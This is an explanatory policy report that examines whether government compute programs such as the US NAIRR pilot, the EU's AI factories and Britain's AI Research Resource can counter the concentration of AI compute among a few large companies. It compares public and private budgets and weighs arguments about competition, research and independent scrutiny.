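# Whether Public Compute Programs Can Offset the Concentration Effects of Compute Governance

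## What compute governance and public compute programs are

Compute governance is the set of public rules that regulate artificial intelligence through the computing it depends on: the chips, the data centers that house them, the cloud companies that rent them out, and the amount of calculation used to train a model. Public compute programs are government schemes that give researchers and companies free or subsidised time on AI hardware. If a government requires anyone who trains a very large model to report the training run, test the model for dangers and guard it against theft, building such a model costs more. A company that already owns a hundred thousand chips can absorb the extra cost more easily than a newcomer can. The question for this report is whether giving the newcomer free time on a public supercomputer would offset that disadvantage.

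The question arises because a few companies already hold most of the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that private industry had most AI compute and that three "hyperscalers", Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the cloud market outside China. Most major developers of large models belonged to a hyperscaler or had a partnership with one. In this debate, concentration means that few companies hold the compute and the ability to build leading models. The frontier is the most capable models at a given date, together with the machines and companies that produce them.

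### Units of compute

Compute is processing power, and its smallest unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP, or less than 1/200 as much.

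Most of this work runs on chips called GPUs. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Real training runs get well below that peak, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30% of it. At that rate, an H100 performs about 10^18 FLOP in one GPU-hour (one GPU used for one hour). A run the size of GPT-4's would then take about 19 million GPU-hours and cost about $105 million at the paper's cloud price of $5.60 an hour.

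Public programs allocate time in the same unit but in much smaller amounts. The UK government's guide to its AI Research Resource, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, lists an entry-level award of up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep four or five GPUs running continuously.

Stocks of chips are harder to compare because they mix models and generations. The H100-equivalent expresses any stock as the number of H100s with the same processing speed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, did the conversion in 2024 for the first machines in the US public program. They held about 29,000 GPUs, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised systems, with a combined peak of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which CSET converted to roughly 5,000 H100s. This number is much smaller than the GPU count because most of the GPUs were in Summit, an aging supercomputer due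 to close in October 2024. The unit is also imprecise, because Nvidia made versions of the H100 with different speeds. CSET's result implies about 750 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. At the 990 trillion in the other paper, the same machines come to about 3,800 H100s.

No one could have trained a single model on all 5,000 chips either, because they belonged to six computing centers. A training cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to train one model together, and the size of the largest cluster matters more for frontier training than the national total.

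### The rules, and how they might concentrate AI

Governments have used or considered four main tools:

- Export controls bar the sale of advanced chips to particular countries. The United States imposed them on sales to Chinese organizations in October 2022 and revised them a year later.
- Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 drew such a line at 10^26 and required US developers above it to notify the government and share the results of safety tests.
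- Licensing would make developers get permission before they use very large amounts of compute. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, describes a 2026 executive order on frontier models as stopping short of it.
- Customer checks oblige cloud providers to find out who is renting large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify account holders. Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers.

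President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, so it serves here only as an example of such rules.

These tools could favor large companies through fixed compliance costs, since a reporting system or a security audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run and 50% to that of a $10 million one. The standard answer is to set the threshold so high that small developers never meet it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, and conclude that no university lab or start-up would operate at that level. But their calculation prices a run of GPT-4's size, which is a fifth of the threshold. The same arithmetic for 10^26 FLOP gives about $520 million, which strengthens their case.

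That protection weakens over time, though. As training runs grow and chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will apply to more and more developers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that customer checks with a high threshold today might eventually cover a sizable part of the industry, and they want regulators to review such thresholds at least once a year.

Compute governance can also concentrate access to compute by restricting supply. If a rule reduces the number of chips on sale, the price rises and the buyers with the least money drop out first. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on AI chip production as a way to slow the whole field, and expect it to hurt most those who already struggle to afford compute. Export controls differ because they shut out buyers abroad and, if anything, leave more chips for buyers at home, so the concentration they cause should be mainly between countries.

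Rules that allow only approved developers to use large amounts of compute can also make approval commercially valuable, which gives approved firms a reason to keep others from getting it. Critics of licensing, such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, have warned of barriers to competition and of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer the regulator. The same worry applies to a more speculative idea in Sastry and colleagues' paper, a "compute reserve", in which a public body would buy most leading AI chips, release them at a pace it judged safe, and could refuse to supply buyers it had not vetted.

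Free GPU time directly replaces chips that a user cannot buy, but it helps with compliance costs only to the extent that the user can spend the money saved on lawyers and auditors. It does not help a developer who lacks a license, unless access to the GPUs includes the required permission.

### Allocation as a form of governance

The paper by Sastry and colleagues is the fullest account of why governments might regulate AI through compute, and it treats public provision of compute as part of the same project. It argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips, chips are countable, and only a handful of firms can make the best ones. A government can use these properties to see who is building what, to enforce prohibitions, or to change who has compute and for what purpose. The paper calls this last use allocation,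 and its leading examples are government investment in AI supercomputers and the distribution of time on them through the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

In this framework, a public compute program is a kind of compute governance rather than a remedy for it. It is easier to ask whether one offsets the other if "governance" means only the rules and providing compute has its own name. But the broader usage is a reminder that a government that gives out compute is also exercising power over who builds AI.

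Why give out compute in particular? The paper's argument is that markets undersupply some valuable work, including research with no commercial payoff and independent checks on what companies say about their models. Academic compute has grown far more slowly than industry's, and this is one reason professors have left for companies, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation of researchers. Compute also differs from data and software in that two teams cannot use the same chip at the same time. A government can publish a dataset for everyone, but it has to ration GPU-hours, and rationing means choosing. (A footnote concedes that many economists would rather hand out cash than goods.)

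The paper says that narrowing the gap between the AI industry and academia, start-ups and community projects "may become important", especially given the risks when a few actors hold great power. It names this as one goal of ideas like NAIRR, but points out two ways to miss it. Extra compute is of little use without people who know how to run large jobs on it. And if the government provides compute by buying credits from existing cloud companies, which is the quickest way to start, it may strengthen the largest of those companies.

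The paper's separate discussion of centralized power is concerned with the state instead. It describes control over computation as currently "fairly widely distributed" and warns that greater central authority over large stocks of compute would put a crucial resource in fewer hands, and that corporations could turn that authority to their own ends. The claim of wide distribution seems to conflict with the same paper's description of three hyperscalers dominating the cloud, and with a footnote acknowledging that large data centers and the chip supply chain are extremely concentrated. Both passages can be right if one concerns how much companies dominate the market and the other concerns how much the state controls companies. A big public program could reduce company dominance while increasing state control. Nineteen people wrote the paper, five of them then at OpenAI, and they state that they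 do not all agree with every claim in it.

### Where the three programs came from

The American program was conceived first. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much US academic research, to set up a task force with the White House science office. That group, the NAIRR Task Force, published *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* in January 2023. The report described an "access divide" in which computing power and data had collected in large firms, rich universities and national laboratories, and top researchers were leaving academia for a small set of corporations. Private investment in AI had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, while the number of new AI companies fell.

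The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for the computers, data and other resources. It wanted the hardware to have both "capacity", the ability to serve many users, and "capability", the ability to train the most demanding models. For capability, it wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Its case rested on a divide that training-compute thresholds had not caused, since Order 14110, with its 10^26 threshold, came nine months later.

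That order did link the two policies. Besides imposing the reporting duty, it gave NSF 90 days to start a NAIRR pilot, which the agency launched in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations (NSF, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*). For a year, the United States had something close to the bargain in the opening example, with a duty on the largest developers and free compute for everyone else. The duty ended with the order, but the pilot continued, and NSF has since invited proposals for an operations center that would turn it into a lasting service.

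The list of donors lends some support to the warning about cloud credits. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits on its own cloud, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its own platform. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are also partners. The program therefore depends partly on what the leading companies choose to give, although it is meant to widen access beyond them.

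The European Union paired rules with compute more deliberately. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2023 that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. The Commission launched the innovation package in January 2024, weeks after political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's *More support for artificial intelligence start-ups to boost innovation* (2024) says start-ups would get "privileged access to supercomputers".

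The legal basis for AI factories is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024). It defines an AI factory as a service built around all or part of an AI-optimised supercomputer, with a data center, dedicated access and support staff. The preamble presents the scheme as a complement to the "guardrails" of the AI Act and ties its timing to the date when the Act applies. This comes close to an official statement that free compute belongs with regulation, but the preamble does not call the compute compensation. Access also has its own approval process. Start-ups and small firms get dedicated access, but only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible.

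Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with the Future of Compute Review, which assessed the country's computing needs, and £100 million in the March 2023 budget. Ministers tripled the funding to £300 million on the first day of the AI Safety Summit that November, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, a notice from UKRI, the national research funding body. The money went to two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government said at the time that researchers would use them to test the safety features of advanced models and to work on drug discovery and clean energy. In its current guidance, the government describes an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI and opens access to small and medium-sized companies as well as academics.

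### Three meanings of "offset"

The founders of these programs hoped to use them for different things, from training trillion-parameter models to testing the safety of other people's models. Whether public compute offsets concentration depends heavily on which use one has in mind.

The most demanding meaning is matching the frontier, with people using public compute to train models as good as the best of the day. The task force's "capability" aim points in this direction, and so does the EU regulation, under which an existing supercomputer can qualify as an AI factory only if it has enough resources to train large general-purpose models. Matching the frontier would add a real competitor to the handful of leading companies. But Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the compute behind a frontier model will keep rising and only a few actors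 will be able to afford it. A public program would need to obtain a frontier-size cluster, reserve it for one project for months, and then replace it about as often as the companies replace theirs.

A program could instead help its users follow the frontier at a stated distance, training models as capable as the best ones of, say, a year or two earlier. This is easier because algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, so the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls every year even while the cost of reaching the newest level climbs. The program should state the distance because almost any program follows the frontier at some distance, and a lag of six months has very different consequences from a lag of five years. CSET's study of the early NAIRR pilot gives a useful estimate. The computing time awarded to AI projects came to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, probably enough to train GPT-3.5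 or Claude 2 once, but too little for GPT-4. Even training one of the smaller models would have required giving a single project all the time, which many projects shared. A follower can compete with the leaders if most of its customers are content with last year's abilities, but it will do less to reduce concentration if they will pay a great deal for the newest model.

The third meaning leaves out the race and counts valuable work that needs no frontier training. Researchers can probe an existing model's weaknesses, study its inner workings, adapt it to a new language, or train a specialised model for one scientific problem, such as AlphaFold 2 for proteins. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, places the EU machines' strength in this kind of work. It judges them well suited to public research and to training mid-sized models, useful to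 businesses mainly for prototypes and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and unable to match the largest private clusters.

A program could fully achieve this and still leave the same few companies in the lead. It might weaken their position indirectly, for instance by letting outsiders check the companies' claims about their products. But most of this work uses far less compute than any threshold set at the frontier. Such a rule barely affects the researchers who do it, so their free GPU time is mostly a new benefit rather than compensation for something the rule took away.

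## The case that public compute widens who can build AI

Supporters of public compute disagree about what it can achieve. Some expect it to produce new model builders who can compete with the leading companies. Others think this is the wrong test, and want public compute for researchers, independent evaluators and firms whose work is far from the frontier. Official documents usually contain both arguments, though the two rest on different premises.

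### From free compute to new competitors

Companies must pay to train an AI model before it earns any money. The European Commission's *Communication on boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that free time on the EU's supercomputers would spare startups this expense. Large cloud platforms had become the main place to train models, and the Commission judged them too expensive for young companies. It cited a count of more than 600 European startups in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), a third of which were developing models, and said they could not raise enough money to train those models and grow. It estimated that free supercomputer time could save each company tens of millions of euros, and expected training times to fall from 6–9 months to a few weeks. The Commission wanted a "contestable" market, which in economics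 means one that newcomers can enter easily enough to keep established firms in check.

Both figures assume very large awards. At the cloud price of $5.60 per GPU-hour that Sastry and colleagues use, a company would need about 3.6 million free GPU-hours to save $20 million. Interface describes a "fast lane" into the AI factories that is capped at 50,000 GPU-hours. That is worth about $280,000, so savings on the Commission's scale could come only from larger awards. The promised speed also requires many chips, because a supercomputer shortens a training run by using more of them at once. A run that takes six months on 1,000 chips needs nearly 9,000 to finish in three weeks.

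The biggest AI factories have up to 25,000 chips, according to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), so one such run would occupy about a third of the machine. The plan describes these factories as essential to training current models, but argues that leading the next generation will take "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips. Fifteen months earlier, the Commission had promised to help European startups become "global frontrunners". It now tied that goal to the gigafactories, which had not yet been built.

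The American argument depends more on people. The NAIRR Task Force hoped that public machines would slow the loss of researchers to industry and give students a place to learn. Companies would then hire the graduates. They could also use the results, because the task force wanted federally funded software to be open source by default, with an exception for small businesses. Startups could use the machines for their own research, but only if they had already won a federal small-business research grant or something similar.

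New competitors would be a slow by-product of this plan. The task force set four goals: innovation, diversity of talent, capacity and trustworthy AI. Competition between AI companies was not one of them. Its budget assumed that the average user would need about as much computing as a typical academic user of existing supercomputers. Even the machine for trillion-parameter models was not a bid for the lead, because the task force's own report notes that Google had announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021 and a Beijing institute one with 1.75 trillion. (Parameter counts are only a rough guide, since models differ in how many of their parameters they use at a time.)

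Britain has the most direct plan for turning free compute into companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes a public system that is short of capacity, split between disciplines and often closed to new entrants. It proposes opening the AI Research Resource to everyone while concentrating time on the most ambitious projects, a principle it calls "inclusivity, but not equality". Through the government's ordinary route for small companies, a firm can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months to develop a product before launch. A separate share of the machines goes to the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million and can offer promising British startups investment and data along with compute. This makes Britain's case that public compute widens who can build AI more plausible than a case that relies on compute alone.

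Startups want the compute. In June 2026 Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total. The average request was about 330,000 GPU-hours, and the total would cover roughly three and a half training runs the size of GPT-4's. Some applicants wanted to build frontier models. But the compute is free, so applicants have reason to ask for a lot, and applications are weak evidence of whether they could compete with OpenAI or Google. DSIT expects public machines to make up only a small share of British compute. It plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, but expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold over about the same period.

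### What the market fails to provide

In an evidence annex to the roadmap, DSIT (2025) makes the case for taxpayer funding of compute. It reports that one H100 costs up to £36,000 and that demand for UKRI's cluster of AI GPUs exceeded supply by 350%. It identifies the market failure as an under-provision of public compute, which it describes as a case of the under-provision of public goods.

As it stands, this argument is circular because it defines the problem as the absence of the proposed solution. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Published research fits this definition, as does a model that anyone may download and study, but a GPU-hour does not. The public-goods argument therefore supports free compute for open research much better than free compute for a startup's private product.

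A different market failure could justify helping startups. Investors may be unable to tell a good AI team from a bad one until the team has trained a model, but training one takes the money that investors are withholding. The European Commission's complaint about missing investment lends some support to this explanation. On this view, free compute works as seed money and should go to promising but unproven teams.

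For the competition argument to hold, compute must also be the main thing holding newcomers back, rather than data, staff or customers. Awards must be large enough to train a serious model, and the company must survive after its award ends, when it will have to run the model for its customers and then train a better one. The most informative test would compare startups that won large awards with applicants that narrowly missed out. If after several years the winners had raised no more money, attracted no more customers and built no better models than the near-winners, the argument would be wrong. Public compute would also fail as a remedy for concentration if the winners did well but then sold themselves to the companies they were supposed to challenge.

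### A public option for AI

Whoever receives a grant of free compute keeps the resulting model. Advocates of a "public option" for AI think governments should go further and support models that stay in public hands. A public option usually means a public service that operates alongside private ones, as public universities do. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, has argued for government-owned computing and models run by public employees, partly so that the state depends less on a few contractors. A white paper on "public AI" from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, treats compute, data and models as parts of one public project. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, uses "public AI" more loosely. Its white paper includes work by nonprofits and companies if the results serve the public and remain open to it.

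The economic case for a public option holds as long as its model is good enough for most purposes, because a private company that raises its prices or changes its terms will then lose customers to it. A hospital that wants to summarise records, for instance, might switch to a model one year behind the frontier. Public ownership also has an advantage over grants to startups. If a larger rival buys a startup that received a grant, the sale could undo the grant's benefits, and public ownership would prevent such a sale.

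This requires more of the state than handing out GPU-hours does. The government must hire people who can build models, replace each model as it falls behind, and keep paying for the chips that run the model for users. It must also offer something that the models companies already release for anyone to download do not. That might be published training data or a guarantee that the model will stay available. If a well-funded public model attracted few users and had no visible effect on private companies' prices or terms, the case for it as a check on concentration would fail, even if the model were good.

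### Matching machines to firms

In *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), Interface rejects competition with frontier developers as a way to judge public compute. It says the EU's original plans assumed that commercial demand would follow once the machines existed. Critics reply that Europe has few companies training frontier language models, so there is too little demand to justify the money. Interface thinks these critics are generalising from a handful of unusual firms to every firm that uses AI.

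It proposes to treat public compute as a problem of matching infrastructure to firms, whose needs depend on what they do and how far they have developed a product. A frontier developer needs a huge specialised cluster and will probably want its own. The French company Mistral, for example, has raised $830 million in debt for data centers. A startup that analyses medical scans may need far fewer chips, but it also needs strict protection for patient data and engineers who can help it use the machine. Once it has a product, it may instead need a service that keeps the model running around the clock. An AI factory could therefore suit the medical startup even if it were useless to Mistral.

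Public compute should therefore be judged on additionality, meaning whether it led to work that would not have happened without it. Interface chose Poland as its case because the country ranks low on the EU's innovation scoreboard. In a strong technology hub, a public machine may mostly serve firms that would have found compute anyway. In a weaker one, the public program has to help create demand by training people and connecting firms with funders. That makes Poland a good place to look for additionality, but Interface could not yet measure any because neither Polish factory was running. Interface's ten interviews instead record what firms and their supporters expect to need.

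The EU's machines also appear to be a poor match for companies. In its earlier study of the first thirteen AI factories, Interface found that universities and research institutes dominated the partnerships running them. Only three factories offered access to funders or a wider network of grants. Nine covered at least five industries each, which makes it harder to build the specialised data and staff that the matching argument depends on.

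If the match improves, more firms would build AI products, but how much that reduces concentration depends on whether specialised models keep their value. If a firm's own model reads scans better than any general-purpose system can, the leading companies would not dominate that market. But if the next general model reads them just as well, the firm may end up as another customer of those companies, and Interface's argument would have less bearing on concentration. The argument itself would fail if the firms that received free compute would otherwise have bought the same amount.

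### Research and scrutiny that need independent machines

The second camp also argues that public compute helps outsiders learn how the leading models behave. The companies that build these models know most about their behavior and have commercial reasons to publish selectively. Outsiders can check the models more freely on machines that the companies do not control. The NAIRR Task Force listed auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that public compute should support, and wanted advocacy groups as well as universities to have the chance to do such work. In Britain, DSIT reserves part of the AI Research Resource for the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models and attacks them to find their weaknesses. DSIT says the institute has to be able to work independently and on trusted infrastructure.

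Testing a model takes much less compute than training one. As a rule of thumb, a language model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on a million test questions involving 1,000 tokens each would therefore take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 140 GPU-hours at the training speed assumed earlier. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real figure might be several times higher, but it would still be well within the UK's entry-level award of 10,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, a training run the size of GPT-4's takes about 19 million GPU-hours.

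A small amount of compute can also matter a great deal to ordinary science. DSIT gives the example of RETFound, a model that researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital built to detect disease from images of the retina. They trained it on 1.6 million images with 8 to 16 GPUs over one month, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours. The cost of a few such runs would be negligible for a frontier company, but these researchers lacked compute and had to store the data securely, so they shrank the images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128. This discarded more than 98% of the pixels and limited the detail available to the model.

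However, examiners need more than public machines to scrutinize AI models. They can run a model on public hardware only if its developer has released it or agreed to hand it over. Otherwise they have to query it through the company's own service, on its chips and its terms. Donated compute raises a related problem, since several of the companies that outsiders might want to examine are also partners in the NAIRR pilot. The people best placed to question these companies critically may also not get time on the machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, found that most public compute programs mainly serve research communities rather than wider public-interest uses.

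The case for scrutiny therefore depends on access to the models, independence from their makers, and someone acting on the findings. It would be weak if well-equipped outside examiners kept finding only what the companies had already disclosed, or if they found serious faults and neither regulators nor customers responded, a problem that more GPU-hours would not fix.

### Does this lower the bar?

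A skeptic could say that supporters of public compute chose a goal they could meet. On this view, governments talked about training the largest models, companies moved further ahead, and supporters then claimed that matching the frontier had never been the goal. The Commission's shifting ambitions give this criticism some basis, and almost any program would meet the goal of "supporting useful research."

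The NAIRR Task Force included both research and scrutiny in its January 2023 plan, before any of the three programs had opened, so they were not late substitutes for competition. Additionality is also a stricter test than it appears, because a public machine could help train an impressive model and still fail if the developer would otherwise have rented the chips. The task force wanted an independent evaluator, at $5 million a year, to compare results with what would have happened without the program. Oversubscribed programs are well placed to make this comparison because every round of awards leaves credible applicants who received nothing. A program that doesn't publish such a comparison has indeed lowered its standard for success.

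The objection does hold against supporters who cite better retinal models or more thorough safety tests as proof that newcomers can now enter the market.

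## The case that public compute leaves concentration in place

Critics of public compute argue that the programs are too small to change which companies lead, and that they run on chips and clouds from the companies they are supposed to counterbalance. A program could face only one of these objections, since a tiny machine can be fully independent of those companies and a government could rent a huge one from Microsoft.

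### Public budgets against private ones

In 2024 a researcher new to the field estimated how far the NAIRR Task Force's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years would go if the program existed only to compete with industry on large models. The estimate assumes that both sides spend everything on compute, train only large models and never switch their machines off. No real program would work this way, but these assumptions are the most favorable to the plan.

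The estimate's first method counts chips. It assumes that NAIRR spends $750 million on H100s every two years, starting in 2026, and that six companies (Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent) repeat their 2023 purchases of H100s on the same schedule, at $30,000 a chip. It also assumes that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every two years. NAIRR ends up with 3.07 × 10^20 FLOP per second and the companies with 6.13 × 10^21, or 20 times as much. At 990 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, that is about 310,000 H100-equivalents for NAIRR and 6.2 million for the companies.

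The ratio of 20 comes entirely from the budgets, which are about $15 billion of company money in each round and $750 million for NAIRR. Both sides pay the same prices and benefit from the same improvements, so cheaper chips can't close the gap.

The second method leaves out chips and estimates how many operations each side's money could buy over the whole period. It projects industry's budget by extending the private AI investment reported in Stanford University's AI Index in a straight line. By this estimate, NAIRR could buy 1.96 × 10^36 FLOP and industry 4.05 × 10^38, about 200 times as much. (These figures are for the 16-bit number format common in training. The ratio for the 32-bit format is about 220.) Across the two methods, NAIRR would have between a tenth and a hundredth of industry's compute, or somewhat less.

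The second method's totals can't be right, though. They imply that NAIRR could train 39 billion models the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023. The author called this unrealistic and suspected a mistake in the calculations. Under the first method, 3.07 × 10^20 FLOP per second for six years gives 5.8 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for about 1,200 such models at peak speed, or 350 at the 30% of peak that Sastry and colleagues assume. Even that is too high, because many of the chips would arrive late in the period. The second method's total is more than 30 million times the first's. Its ratio may still be usable, since an error in the price of compute would inflate both sides equally.

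The author also thought the results made NAIRR look stronger than it would be. A real program has to pay for data, software, staff and the equipment that connects the chips, and training typically gets only 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed. Most of this applies to companies too, so correcting for it would lower both totals without changing the ratio much. Other assumptions do favor NAIRR, because a real NAIRR would divide its machines among hundreds of projects and would first need money from Congress. The estimates for companies may also be too low. The first method holds their purchases at the 2023 level. The second uses investment figures that may leave out publicly traded companies' own spending on AI, and it projects them in a straight line although spending has been growing exponentially.

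The comparison is unfavourable to NAIRR, however, because it sets a single program against a whole industry. Dividing $15 billion among six companies gives $2.5 billion each, only about three times NAIRR's purchase. If NAIRR had put all its money into chips for one model, it would have been a small but recognisable competitor by the standards of 2023.

That is no longer true. In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products, 110% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the $2.25 billion that the task force wanted for NAIRR's resources equals less than two days of sales. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises the company's filing. At that pace, their purchases would total about $480 billion over two years. Using that figure instead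 of the $15 billion in the first method raises the ratio from 20 to about 640.

The new figure is rough. Nvidia's sales include networking equipment and complete systems, while the estimate covered only the cost of chips. Hyperscalers also use much of the hardware to run models for customers or rent it to other companies, so not all of it is available for training. But the figure omits the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Even allowing generously for all this, the gap is still likely to be hundreds to one.

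The gap also widens unless public budgets grow as fast as private ones. To keep a constant share of Nvidia's data center sales, a program would have had to more than double its spending in the past year. Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, or about 80% a year, which is the most ambitious growth target among the three programs. That target is for computing power, which should be easier to increase at that rate than spending, because each new generation of chips provides more computing power for the same money.

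The scale argument is therefore a very strong reason to doubt that a budget like NAIRR's could match the frontier. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a public program could follow at a distance, because last year's capabilities keep getting cheaper, and it hardly applies to research and scrutiny. A safety test that takes a few hundred GPU-hours still takes the same number after Microsoft buys another hundred thousand chips. The analysis behind the estimate reaches a similar conclusion, recommending that NAIRR concentrate on socially valuable research that industry neglects.

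### Paying the companies that the program should balance

Critics raised the complaint about suppliers before the programs existed. In October 2021, while the NAIRR Task Force was gathering advice, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged it to reconsider the whole idea. Their summary of the case, *Democratize AI?* (2021), argues that the only realistic way to build NAIRR soon was to license it from the large technology companies, and that doing so would extend the power the program was meant to counter.

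In their full comments, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) attribute the AI boom to computing power and data that a few companies already held, rather than to scientific breakthroughs. They argue that no institution independent of those companies could build and maintain computing on the necessary scale in the short or medium term. The companies also supply the software and working environments that AI researchers use, so a program that used their clouds would also adopt their way of doing research.

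The critics' best evidence came from NAIRR's supporters. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended partnerships with companies to avoid the start-up costs of a government data center. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, had told the journal *Science* that building such a center would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

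AI Now Institute and Data & Society also expected that a government relying on these companies for its research infrastructure would find it harder to regulate them. They thought public compute would reinforce the idea that serious AI research needs enormous machines, and draw attention away from law, history and the study of how AI affects people. They wanted the government to spend the money instead on scholarships, research on AI's social effects, posts for scholars in federal agencies, and public consultation. They also wanted NSF to stop funding its AI institutes jointly with companies.

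These proposals might do more than GPU-hours to support regulation, but they wouldn't provide GPUs to researchers who need them. Those researchers may then spend ordinary grants on Amazon's cloud. So the fair comparison is between a public program that pays technology companies and many separate grants that also pay them, probably at worse prices.

### What the companies give to NAIRR

The prediction that NAIRR would have to license its machines from the large companies was too strong. The pilot began by offering time on existing supercomputers, including the Department of Energy's Summit. Public institutions were already running large machines in 2021, though these could not keep up with the frontier.

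Corporate contributions make up much of the rest. Besides Nvidia's $24 million of cloud computing and Microsoft's $20 million of credits, NSF lists credits from Amazon for at least 20 research projects and licenses for Google's online programming notebooks. Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social impacts. At the cloud price of $5.60 per GPU-hour used earlier, the Nvidia and Microsoft pledges together would buy nearly 8 million GPU-hours, less than half of what a GPT-4-sized training run takes.

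These are gifts, so taxpayers aren't paying for them. Sarah Myers West, who signed the 2021 comments and later became AI Now's co-executive director, was still skeptical after the pilot opened, as she explained in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). Gifts can create dependence too. Giving away an idle GPU-hour costs a cloud company far less than the list price, and a student who learns on that company's system is a likely future customer.

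Smaller companies also contribute to NAIRR, which weakens the charge that it serves only the largest ones. Voltage Park, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, pledged one million GPU-hours, according to NSF. But the chips are Nvidia H100s, so researchers who use this smaller cloud still rely on Nvidia. The chip startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova offer access to hardware they designed. Hugging Face, which hosts many freely available AI models, pledged 100 grants of computing time. Nvidia, another NAIRR donor, has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer.

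NSF expects this reliance to last. It describes the permanent version of NAIRR as a "lean" structure that will widen access through continued partnerships with leading technology companies. A lean program has little money to replace a donor's compute if the donor leaves. The 2021 critique fits the American program best on this point, even though the companies are giving compute rather than selling it.

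The warning that donated compute could weaken regulation is harder to support. Executive Order 14110 called for the National AI Research Resource pilot and also imposed duties on the largest developers, so the government was at least able to do both at once. No known evidence links the end of those duties to the companies' donations. Better evidence for the warning would be a case in which officials softened a rule or dropped an investigation to protect a program's supply of compute.

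### Do publicly owned machines escape the cloud?

Supporters reply that a government can buy its own machines, as Britain and the EU have done. Owning a supercomputer removes the main risks of renting one. The government decides who uses it, a cloud company can't raise the price halfway through a project, and users don't build their work around one company's commercial services. This answers the 2021 argument for as long as the machine remains useful.

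Britain is now moving partly in the other direction. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (February 2026), a notice to suppliers, describes a planned contract worth up to £250 million, including tax, to add commercial cloud computing to the AI Research Resource until at least March 2029. A single company would act as broker, buying time from several cloud providers and connecting it to the existing public system. It could also sell its own cloud services to the program. According to the notice, Britain will reach its twentyfold expansion with a mix of owned machines and cloud.

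A trial followed in July, when the government's *Cloud access call* (2026) invited small and medium-sized companies to apply for credits worth up to £400,000 each to spend with approved providers. The government planned to choose about 20 projects, and applicants could name the provider they preferred. This gives them some choice, and a broker with several suppliers can switch if one raises prices. But a startup that has built its product on one provider's system will have to pay that provider when the credits run out, or rebuild. If it pays, the program will have brought the provider a customer as well as helping the startup.

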